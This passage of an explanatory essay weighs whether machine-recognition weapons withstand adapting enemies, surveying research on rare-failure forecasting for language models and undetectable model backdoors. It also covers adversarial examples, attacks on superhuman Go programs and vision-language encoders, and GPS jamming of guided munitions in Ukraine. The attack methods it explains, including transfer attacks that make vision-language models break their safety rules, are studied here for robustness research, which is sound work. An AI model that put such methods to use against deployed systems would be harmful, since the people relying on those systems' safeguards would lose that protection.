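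Developers of language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale, even without a clever enemy. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, even if it didn't give one in the test. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extrapolate from small tests. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

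The method assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse experiments simulate people who do not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be much too low when a rare kind of query is missing from the test but present in use. On real user prompts flagged as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tried. They conclude that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster can use one to predict the other. They propose retraining the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast.

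### Why no finite test is enough

Their conclusion is an instance of a more general argument that supports much of the critics' case. Imagine two weapons that give the right answer on every case in a test, however large the test is. One is also right on every case outside the test, so its worst-case error is 0. The other is wrong on one case outside the test, which the enemy can produce, so its worst-case error is 1. Their test results are identical, so no calculation based on those results alone can tell the weapons apart.

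A finite test therefore puts an upper limit on worst-case error only if the testers also assume something about the cases they did not try, such as that similar cases get similar answers or that the enemy cannot produce cases outside T. Whether such an assumption holds for a given weapon is an empirical question, and the argument does not rule out a good answer.

Estimating average error also requires an assumption, but a much weaker one. If test cases and later cases come from the same mix, types of case missing from the test can't add much to the average error, because any common type would probably have appeared in the test. An enemy who can choose the cases can make a rare type common, so each untested type has to be considered separately.

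The philosophical problem of induction applies to everything, including bridges, which nobody has tested under every possible load. But the wind isn't aimed at a bridge's weakest bolt, and engineers have a theory of materials that connects the loads they tested with the loads they didn't. For modern classifiers, the connection between tested and untested cases is weak. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a single training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently once people use them. It finds that this is common in ordinary training, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging and the prediction of clinical risk.

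Worst-case errors can also result from sabotage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The program passes the bank's accuracy checks, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants on any application by changing a few insignificant details. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build such a program from any classifier using digital signatures. Without the key, someone who can query both the original and the altered version cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

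"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for certain simple kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an inspector who has the complete program and its training data. Undetectable backdoors also make it hard to certify that a classifier resists attack. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor would yield a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from a robust one, yet every input would have a near neighbour that fools it.

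These proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, which mathematicians believe but have not proved. They also assume that the saboteur trained the classifier and holds the key, so they do not show that an ordinary enemy could find such inputs in an honestly built weapon. An army that buys its classifier from a contractor, or builds on someone else's model, has more reason to worry. The result also shows how much two systems can differ while agreeing on every test that anyone could practically run.

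The finite-test argument applies to soldiers too, since no exercise can show that a platoon has no blind spot. If soldiers and learned programs differ here, the difference is in what testers can reasonably assume about them. Armies have long experience of how soldiers get fooled, but Gilmer and colleagues warn that learned programs may fail in ways that do not follow the historical patterns of human errors or even of other software.

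### Playing against someone who studies you

Game theorists distinguish precisely between doing well on average and withstanding a particular opponent. As a third invented example, suppose a crowd of rock-paper-scissors players chooses scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Someone who always plays rock wins 50% of rounds against this crowd and loses 25%, while someone who picks at random wins a third and loses a third. Always playing rock therefore looks better when scored against the crowd. But an opponent who notices the pattern will play paper and win every round, while no opponent can do better than break even, on average, against random play.

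Exploitability measures this weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it through the best response, which is the strategy that does best against a given fixed way of playing. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a single policy is:

exploitability = (the result that perfect play guarantees) − (the policy's result against its best response)

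If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, perfect play in rock-paper-scissors guarantees an average of 0. Always playing rock averages −1 against paper, its best response, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Uniformly random play has an exploitability of 0. The crowd corresponds to the fixed benchmark, and the player who switches to paper corresponds to the adapting opponent.

A test against many opponents can expose an exploitable player if some of those opponents adapt. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) used 43 programs, mostly from contests in the early 2000s, which play matches of 1,000 rounds. Many of them try to predict their opponent's next move. Against this population, a program that always played rock lost by 610 points a match on average, and lost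 all 1,000 rounds to its worst opponent. Random play averaged zero. The strongest program, Greenberg, won by 288 points on average and never lost by more than about 4 to any of the others, so a program can have both a high average and a small worst loss. Lanctot and colleagues argue that developers should measure both. They also found that testing against the population somewhat understated how exploitable the programs were, because opponents trained specifically to beat a program usually beat it by more than its worst opponent in the population did.

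The gap is more striking in poker, where the programs tested were among the best in the world at the time. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, examined programs from an annual computer poker competition. In 2016, the matches between the top three were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Lisý and Bowling built an opponent that could look up how a program would play any hand and chose whatever seemed best one move ahead. Every program they tested lost more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it, over four times the 750 that a player would lose by folding every hand.

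Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but Act1 was less exploitable. So a program that does better against ordinary opponents can do worse against an opponent that has studied it, and the critics say the same may happen with weapons and soldiers.

Lisý and Bowling also found that a weak search can make a beatable program look safe. When they restricted their exploiting opponent to a few bet sizes, it lost heavily to a program that played without simplifying the cards. Yet a full calculation showed that a perfect opponent using the same few bets would have beaten that program. When they allowed the exploiter more bet sizes, it won by a wide margin.

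Exploitability is a blunt measure on its own. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, because each loses to the opponent that plays best against them. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a player, for example by how much training the opponent needs. This makes sense for weapons too, because nearly every weapon and every soldier will fail on something, so the worst-case error is often 1 for both. It is more useful to measure how long an enemy would need to find the failure and how much it would cost to reproduce.

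### Committing first

Whoever fields a weapon with fixed software commits to a policy before the enemy responds. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker had to move first, the defender could collect examples of the attack and train the classifier on them, but a defender who moves first has to be ready for every attack that might follow. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search (2020)* makes a similar point about a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Good results against a population of human players do not show how those players might adapt to the program, and a highly exploitable program might start well but eventually do badly.

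Committing first is not always a disadvantage, though. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) observes that announcing "I will play rock" in rock-paper-scissors is a bad idea, but that announcing "I will choose at random" does no harm. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Security planners use the same principle. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) describes attackers who watch a guard's patrols before they strike. The guard can let them learn how often he visits each place, as long as they can't tell where he will be today.

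Randomness helps a weapon that has to recognise its targets less than it helps a player of rock-paper-scissors. No move in that game is correct in itself, but a target has a correct label, so a classifier that gave random answers to stay unpredictable would be wrong much of the time. Goodfellow considers classifiers that answer at random with fixed probabilities. An attacker who finds a case that such a classifier usually gets wrong can keep presenting it and hold the error rate above half.

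Goodfellow calls any fixed model, random or not, a "sitting duck" for an attacker who has found a weak point, and proposes models that keep changing while in use. His deliberately simple example is a classifier that remembers every input and declines to answer when it sees the same one again. This might be acceptable for a spam filter, but it would be awkward for a weapon, since an enemy may own hundreds of identical tanks and the weapon would let most of them pass. More sophisticated updating might avoid that problem but create another, because the weapon in use would no longer be the one that passed its test. Goodfellow noted in 2019 that developers could not yet verify in advance that a model would keep updating itself reliably.

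An army can still be unpredictable in choices that have no right answer, such as the time of an attack, the route or the sensor's viewing angle. That would make it harder for an enemy to prepare a scene that fools the weapon from only one direction. But the classifier then has to work from every direction the army might choose, and the program that Simpson described worked well only from the angle it was trained on.

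## How an opponent finds the inputs that make a machine fail

Step 3 of the adversarial reply is the claim that an enemy who searches can find cases in which a weapon fails far more often than its tests suggest. The arithmetic of average and worst-case error shows that a weapon can have such cases despite an excellent average score, but not that anyone can find them or build them out of paint and plywood. Since about 2013, researchers have tested both possibilities in many experiments, mostly with image classifiers and game-playing programs. None of the systems in the experiments below was a weapon that fires on its own.

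### Four ways to search

The methods of search differ mainly in how much the opponent has to know. The one that needs the most knowledge uses the classifier's gradients. A modern classifier uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a picture into a score for each label. During training, software calculates which small change to each weight would raise the score of the right label, and the list of those changes is the gradient. In what researchers call the white-box setting, the opponent has a copy of the program and can keep the weights fixed while calculating which small change to each pixel would raise the score of a wrong label. Repeating such changes many times usually causes an error.

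An opponent without a copy of the program can train a substitute that imitates it, then search the substitute for errors. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first effective attack of this kind, in 2017. The attack works because a picture that defeats one classifier will often defeat another with a similar structure, which is called transfer. How often this happens is less clear, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Two networks with the same design can differ a good deal internally if their training began from different random weights.

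An opponent who can see only a classifier's labels can still search for inputs that make it fail, by presenting an input, checking the label, changing something and trying again. According to Tramèr and colleagues, attacks that use only the final label can do as well as attacks that use gradients, if they run long enough.

Finally, an opponent can find such inputs by guessing. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures posted on Twitter by users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The app was reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures, but its users, who presumably knew little about machine learning, fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

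### A turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle

In 2017 there was good reason to doubt that altered images would fool machines outside a computer. Researchers had found that an altered picture often lost its effect when printed and photographed from another angle or in other light. Lu and colleagues concluded in the title of a paper that year that there was "no need to worry" about such attacks on driverless cars. A weapon's sensor also moves, so an enemy would need an alteration that keeps working as the angle changes.

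*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that a physical object can be made to fool an image classifier from many angles. The researchers searched for a colour pattern that would work on average over many simulated pictures, with different angles, lighting, camera noise and printing errors, rather than in just one picture. They made a toy turtle with this pattern on a commercial 3D printer and took 100 photographs while walking around it. A standard classifier of the time labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. The same classifier correctly labelled a turtle without the pattern every time.

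Athalye and colleagues also printed a baseball, which the classifier labelled an espresso in 59 photographs out of 100 and a baseball in 10. They had picked the wrong labels for both the baseball and the turtle at random, whereas an enemy would choose them for a purpose. The turtle still plainly looked like a turtle to people, but when the classifier did not label it a rifle, it often labelled it a revolver or a holster, so the pattern had still shifted the answer towards guns.

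The experiment answers the objection about viewing angle, but only for the conditions it covered. The simulations that produced the pattern used a plain background and a camera at a nearly fixed distance. A pattern generally has to be more visible to work under a wider range of conditions. In a larger simulation with 200 combinations of object and wrong label, the patterns worked in 83% of views on average, but some did much worse. A coloured pattern would also not affect a radar. Most importantly, Athalye and colleagues had the complete classifier with its gradients, which an army would not give its enemy.

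### Opponents who need not be subtle

The researchers chose to make the turtle's pattern subtle. Most research on defending classifiers also assumes that attackers make only slight changes. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Someone who wanted driverless cars to miss a stop sign could compute a pattern of stickers, but could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

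These attackers can only alter a thing in ways that let it still do its job. The stream must still show the fight, and malware must still run. A tank must still drive and shoot, but it can do so under branches, tarpaulins or a welded cage, none of which has to look natural. Some attackers also have to avoid alarming a person, as when guards stand beside a face-recognition camera. That limit may not apply against an autonomous weapon, because there may be nobody watching who would find a moving haystack suspicious.

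Defences built for small changes can fail completely against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood every attempt to break it with small changes. When they altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, its accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no information about the classifier. This took a median of six tries to produce an error.

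The best-known military example of guesswork is in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran. DARPA was developing a system to detect people for *Squad X*, a programme to give infantry squads autonomous machines that extend what they can see. According to Business Insider, the engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines. The Marines then devised a game in which they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way. Another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

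HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that eight Marines easily beat a DARPA robot that engineers had trained to detect people walking. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds that they worked out how to do it within a day. The Marines had no gradients or substitute model, but they had spent six days helping to train the robot on walking people, so they could guess that its training had not included somersaults.

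This evidence is thin because all three outlets retell one passage of one book, which relies on one man's recollection. The system was also a prototype, and nobody seems to have recorded how often it detected Marines who walked normally. The engineers could presumably have soon added somersaults and boxes to the training data. Still, the story shows that finding a weakness can take little effort when the people searching may try anything and can see at once whether it worked. It also shows why six days of cooperative testing did not reveal the weakness, since people have no reason to somersault towards a robot unless they are trying to beat it.

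### Go programs that beat champions and lose to a trick

The DARPA system may have had these weaknesses only because it was immature. The board game Go provides a stricter test, because its best programs are far better than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and users can make it stronger by letting it search more.

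In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak versions and then stronger ones. The program could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It could only make legal moves.

The first attack led the Go program KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games and took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attack lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated their search for weaknesses against the repaired KataGo, they found a different one. The new attacker drew KataGo into building a large ring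 of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped sharply only one move before it lost the ring.

The ring attack won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the repaired KataGo, at a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best human players. Against the original KataGo at that setting, it won 97.3% of games. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

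The attacking program is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by bringing about positions that KataGo misjudges, which is what the critics expect an enemy to do to a weapon. This does not show that amateurs are less exploitable than KataGo, which beats them easily. But KataGo fails in a different way, since it lost to a weak player by making a blunder that people easily avoid.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played on a public Go server without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since beaten several other strong programs in the same way.

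An attack seems to carry over to another machine better when the attacker understands why it works. When Wang and colleagues ran their attacking program unchanged against two other superhuman Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. The human expert, who understood why the attack worked, beat Leela Zero, one of the two, even when the program searched 100,000 positions a move. An enemy that learns to beat one weapon may therefore find that the exact trick fails on the next model but the idea behind it still works.

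KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals trained with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. In years of play, its human opponents did not find them, because they were trying to win by playing good Go.

Go differs from target recognition. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and the cause may be self-play, which is not how developers train a classifier to recognise tanks. But Go should be an easy case for the defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, that the machine trains for a contest from the beginning, and that on average it plays far better than people. An enemy in war has many more options than a Go player.

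### Poker, and a game without holes

The strong poker programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost heavily to an opponent built to exploit them. This opponent used each bet a program made to update its estimate of that program's cards. Even when the opponent could only call or fold, it won about half a big blind per hand from Slumbot and 0.4 from Act1.

Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as if they were the same, which the programs did because no-limit poker has too many situations to compute. The opponent exploited the differences they ignored. A classifier that sorts everything it sees into a short list of labels also ignores differences, although the analogy is loose. The poker evidence is weaker than the Go evidence in one respect, because the poker programs had earned their ranking against other programs, not against human experts.

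Poker also provides a counterexample to the strongest version of step 3, that a search for failures always succeeds. In 2015, researchers essentially solved the simpler limit version of the game, where the rules fix the size of every bet. Their program, Cepheus, took more than 900 years of processor time to compute and leaves an opponent almost no weaknesses to find. But this was possible because every situation in limit poker, about 10^14 of them, can be listed in advance, and nobody can list everything an enemy might put in front of a camera.

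In some games between these extremes, more training makes a program harder to beat. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Opponents trained to beat Solly did well against an early version and steadily worse as Solly gained experience. Each opponent had a fixed and fairly modest amount of training, so one trained for longer might have done better.

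### Defences that stop the attack they know

The natural response to a known trick is to train the machine on it. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacking program soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at the superhuman setting, still attacking rings but in a slightly different way.

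Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They wanted a Go program that would avoid blunders people don't make and that nobody could beat with few resources. Training on hand-made examples of the ring attack did not achieve this. According to the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, a newly trained attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at the superhuman setting, and 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. Another attacker found a new "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and cannot take back what it needs. In February 2024 the developer added examples of both attacks to the training. A further attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even with the larger amount of search.

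For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker, trained the defender against it, then trained a new attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender, beat it in 81% of games. When the defender searched eight times as much, the same attacker won only 4% of games. The ninth attacker, which had more training, won 42% even against a defender that searched far longer.

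The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design common in newer image programs. The new network had the same weakness and lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

Both groups of Go researchers had suggested another remedy, training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later tested this on the video game Street Fighter. Programs trained this way were harder to exploit than a program trained only against the game's built-in opponent, but a dedicated opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

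Image classifiers have gone through the same cycle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020 almost every proposed defence came with a test of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences again and got past all of them. Many of the original tests had reused attacks that beat earlier defences, with too little change to suit the new ones, so the new defences had passed what amounted to a fixed set of attacks.

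One defence worked by making the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, and it reportedly kept 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated usable gradients by averaging over many nearby pictures, and their attack cut accuracy to 0.16%. A second defence was claimed to detect 71% of altered pictures, but the new attack fooled the classifier every time without ever setting off the detector. Another defence fell only from 55% to 37% accuracy, though training on attacked pictures alone did better than that.

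Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Resisting a known attack is therefore poor evidence that a defence will resist the next one. They also found that they could not rely on automatic attacks, because the best one at the time only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely by hand.

### Newer image models

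The thirteen defences date from 2018 to 2020. Ordinary image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but resistance to attack has not automatically improved with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that the standard automatic attack pushes nearly every model below 10% accuracy unless developers have hardened the model. It also notes a complaint that this attack alters pictures enough for software to detect the change, which would help a defender somewhat. But Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated several defences that relied on detecting changes.

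*VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 classifiers hardened against attack on the main public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and 30 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. As its subtitle says, these classifiers have a hidden loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. An army that chose between two classifiers by their scores on a fixed benchmark would therefore tend to buy the one that is easier to attack. The leaderboard also covers only small changes to each pixel, so a high rank does not show that a classifier can withstand larger changes, such as the bag over the stop sign.

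Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take a picture and answer questions about it in words. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that neither sharper input pictures nor a larger language component made several openly available models harder to attack. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language component can use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that works on the encoder alone. If a weapon's maker used a publicly available encoder, an enemy could download the same one without capturing the weapon.

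How well attacks transfer between the newest models is still uncertain. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) presents picture attacks that transfer to leading commercial models whose internals the attackers cannot see. It cites an earlier paper whose title reports "failures to find" pictures that each make several vision-language models break their safety rules. Making a model break its rules is harder than making it misread a picture, so both results can be right.

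### What the opponent has to know

The attackers in the experiments above had very different advantages, and only some of these have an obvious counterpart for an enemy under fire.

| Experiment | What the attackers had | Nearest counterpart in war |
|---|---|---|
| Turtle (Athalye and colleagues) | The complete classifier, with gradients | Software extracted from a captured weapon, or a public model that the maker built on |
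| Ring attack (Wang and colleagues) | Unlimited questions to KataGo's network, but not its weights | A captured weapon running on the enemy's own test range |
| Poker (Lisý and Bowling) | The program's choice for every hand it might hold | Captured weapons tested on many staged scenes |
| Random lines (Gilmer and colleagues) | The classifier's answers, six of them in the median case | Seeing which decoys a weapon attacks |
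| Marines (Business Insider) | Six days beside the robot and freedom to experiment | Watching the weapon in use |

The easiest way for an enemy to get the kind of access the Go researchers had is to capture a weapon. One-way weapons sometimes fail to explode, so some will be left behind. Encryption can make the software hard to extract, but an enemy who can switch on the sensor and see what it locks on to doesn't need to read the software. They can park a tank in front of the weapon, add things to the tank, and note when the weapon stops locking on.

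Without a captured weapon, the enemy learns only from engagements, and the results are hard to interpret. A drone that misses a tank may have misread it or had a broken fin. The Go attacker, by contrast, saw every move and played an enormous number of games. Random lines and somersaults suggest that a few tries can be enough when a machine has an obvious weakness. Subtler failures, like the ring attack, took a long search to find, and an enemy with only a handful of ambiguous results would probably never have found that attack.

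An army can also make the search harder by changing the software often, so that what the enemy learned from last month's weapon is out of date. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo from different stages of its training had partly different weaknesses, and an attack that beat an early version did not work well against the final one. Frequent changes would not protect the weapon from a trick based on a general idea, as the human expert's games showed. KataGo was also harder to beat when it computed for longer, but a weapon has a small computer and little time in the last seconds of its flight.

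Searching for these inputs will likely take less computation in the future. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations where a game-playing program goes wrong. It uses no gradients and doesn't train an opponent, the step that takes the most computation in the attacks on KataGo. The attacker still has to be able to run the targeted program, so the method makes a captured weapon more useful but doesn't remove the need for one.

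So step 3 is well supported if the enemy can run the weapon or something very like it. If the enemy can only watch the weapon, step 3 is well supported for crude gaps but doubtful for subtle ones. How soon an enemy can do more than watch depends on the war, and the side that fields the weapon can delay this but seldom prevent it.

The defender's one advantage is that a known trick is easy to counter. In the nine-round contest in Go, finding new attacks took eighteen times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. But Tseng and colleagues had a record of every lost game, which an army may lack. A drone that dives into a decoy destroys the evidence of its mistake unless it has already sent back its pictures, and a drone that flies past a disguised tank doesn't register a mistake.

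## What happened to weapons in war after the enemy adapted

The experiments don't show how often enemies in a real war find a weapon's weak points. Several weapons of the past 35 years came with a performance figure and were measured again after the enemy adapted. Most did not recognise targets themselves, so their history bears more on steps 2 and 3 of the adversarial reply (that an enemy chooses part of what reaches the sensors and can make the weapon fail far more often than in tests) than on the comparison with soldiers.

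### Excalibur and Russian jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS to preset coordinates. It had a reputation as a "one shot, one target" weapon, according to The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian military assessments in 2024. More than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but that share fell below 10% over the next several months. The assessors blamed Russian jamming. Ground jammers send their signals up in a cone, and any guided munition that flies through it may lose track of its position.

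Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress of a steeper fall, from 70% when Ukraine first used the shell to 6% six weeks later (quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024). The New York Times' *Some U.S. Weapons Stymied by Russian Jamming in Ukraine* also describes shells that worked well at first and lost their effect as Russian forces adapted. *Russian Jamming Makes Some US Weapons Ineffective in Ukraine* puts the low point in that account at about 5%. The sources give similar low points but differ on where the decline started and how fast it was. They are not fully independent, because the Times drew on Ukrainian reports that the Post had already revealed.

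The Ukrainian assessors counted hits by direct observation, which is better than a manufacturer's estimate. But they warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody saw where many of them landed. The officials who spoke to the Post also had a reason to stress the failures, because they wanted American help with the problem. Guided shells from other countries became less effective too, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody could explain why. Jamming may therefore account for only part of the drop from over 50% to under 10%, although that drop is too large to be the result of careless counting.

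Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using the guided Excalibur shell before the United States stopped sending it, partly because it takes longer to prepare than an ordinary shell. In January 2024 Ukraine's command also asked for the M26, an old unguided rocket that scatters small bombs, because jamming has no effect on it. The gunners came to prefer unguided shells even though a guided shell would easily beat an unguided one on a quiet test range. The critics expect a similar reversal in comparisons between weapons and soldiers, though in this case people aimed both kinds of shell.

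### Patches and new jammers

Weapons can recover, as the JDAM did for a while. The JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary aircraft bomb into a guided one. It surprised the Russians when it arrived in Ukraine in February 2023, but within weeks its success rate fell, and bombs missed by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. In May the manufacturer delivered a version more resistant to jamming. Russian forces stepped up their jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. But Ukrainian assessors put the hit rate above 60% for much of the year, so the bomb remained useful throughout.

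*Jamming JDAM*, from the London defence institute RUSI, explains how GPS receivers and jammers can adapt to each other. A receiver needs a clear line to at least four satellites and can often see more. If it detects a jammer, it can ignore all signals from that direction and navigate by the remaining satellites. The enemy can then place several jammers around the target, so that a receiver that ignores them all has too few satellites left. This resembles the adaptive attacks on image classifiers.

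The GBU-39, a smaller bomb dropped from aircraft, did much better. Nearly 90% of those that Ukraine dropped hit their targets, and the assessors thought its small size made it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. But Ukraine first received it in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024, so the figure covers less than half a year. A version launched from the ground on a rocket failed in Ukraine, apparently in part because of jamming.

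An army can also change its tactics instead of its software. HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, was famous in the war's first year for hitting ammunition depots and command posts. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that by the second year jamming had made it "completely ineffective". That seems exaggerated, since Ukraine still considered the rockets effective. But they could miss by 15 metres or more, so a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge could land in the water. Ukrainian forces sometimes restored the accuracy by first sending drones to destroy the jammers.

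Estimates of how long an advantage lasts vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Patt told Congress that a new weapon works at its peak for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, which roughly fits the JDAM's first decline. Excalibur took months to become nearly useless by the Ukrainian count, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year. A prewar test result could be out of date within any of these periods. The weapons that later improved did so only because someone at the front noticed and reported the failures.

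### Patriot and the Scuds of 1991

Patriot, an American air-defence system, is closer to an autonomous weapon than a GPS-guided shell is. Its radar and computer track incoming missiles and guide interceptors towards them, and it can launch without waiting for an operator. It was first used against ballistic missiles in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired modified Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Hildreth (1992) reports in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, written for Congress, that the Army described earlier engineering tests of Patriot against missiles as completely successful.

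The Scuds fired in the war behaved differently from the missiles in the tests. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and cut its warhead from about 1,000 kilograms to 300, which doubled its range to about 600 kilometres. The longer missile fell faster and was less stable, so it usually broke up on the way down, and its warhead arrived among debris, sometimes on a spiral path. Iraq apparently wanted range and did not plan the break-up, but the debris still acted as decoys. American and Israeli crews fired 158 Patriots, at least 45% of them at debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992).

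The Army lowered its figure for Patriot's success rate in the Gulf War from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992 (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999). In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), Congress's auditors at GAO reported strong evidence that Patriots had destroyed warheads, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, for about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16%. They did not conclude that the true rate was 9%, because the Army had not collected the data needed to determine it.

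The Army's early figures were too high partly because of how it counted. A Patriot explodes near its target, and its computer recorded a probable kill when the interceptor detonated about where the target should have been, even if it was up to six times too far away to do much damage. The Army also took a lack of damage on the ground as a sign of success, but some units never searched for damage, and in Saudi Arabia a single engineer inspected the sites, often after someone had filled in the craters. Crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared they would make the system malfunction. The scoring team consisted of nine officials from the Patriot programme and related Army offices, with staff from Raytheon, which made the missile.

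The strongest challenge came from two MIT researchers who studied television footage of the engagements. In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, Lewis and Postol (1993) found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed even one warhead. Their method relied on a Patriot's fireball staying almost still in the air while the Scud keeps falling at about two kilometres a second. A television camera takes 30 pictures a second, so the Scud moves about 70 metres between pictures. A Patriot has to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to be effective, so the footage can confirm a large miss but not a hit. Lewis and Postol counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the gap between the fireball and the Scud was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between pictures, and the average gap was about ten times that distance.

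Experts from universities, industry and government told GAO (1992) that television footage was an unreliable way to count hits and misses because it lacks depth and has poor image quality. Raytheon staff and the physicist Peter Zimmerman argued in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the two researchers' criteria practically guaranteed that every engagement would count as a failure.

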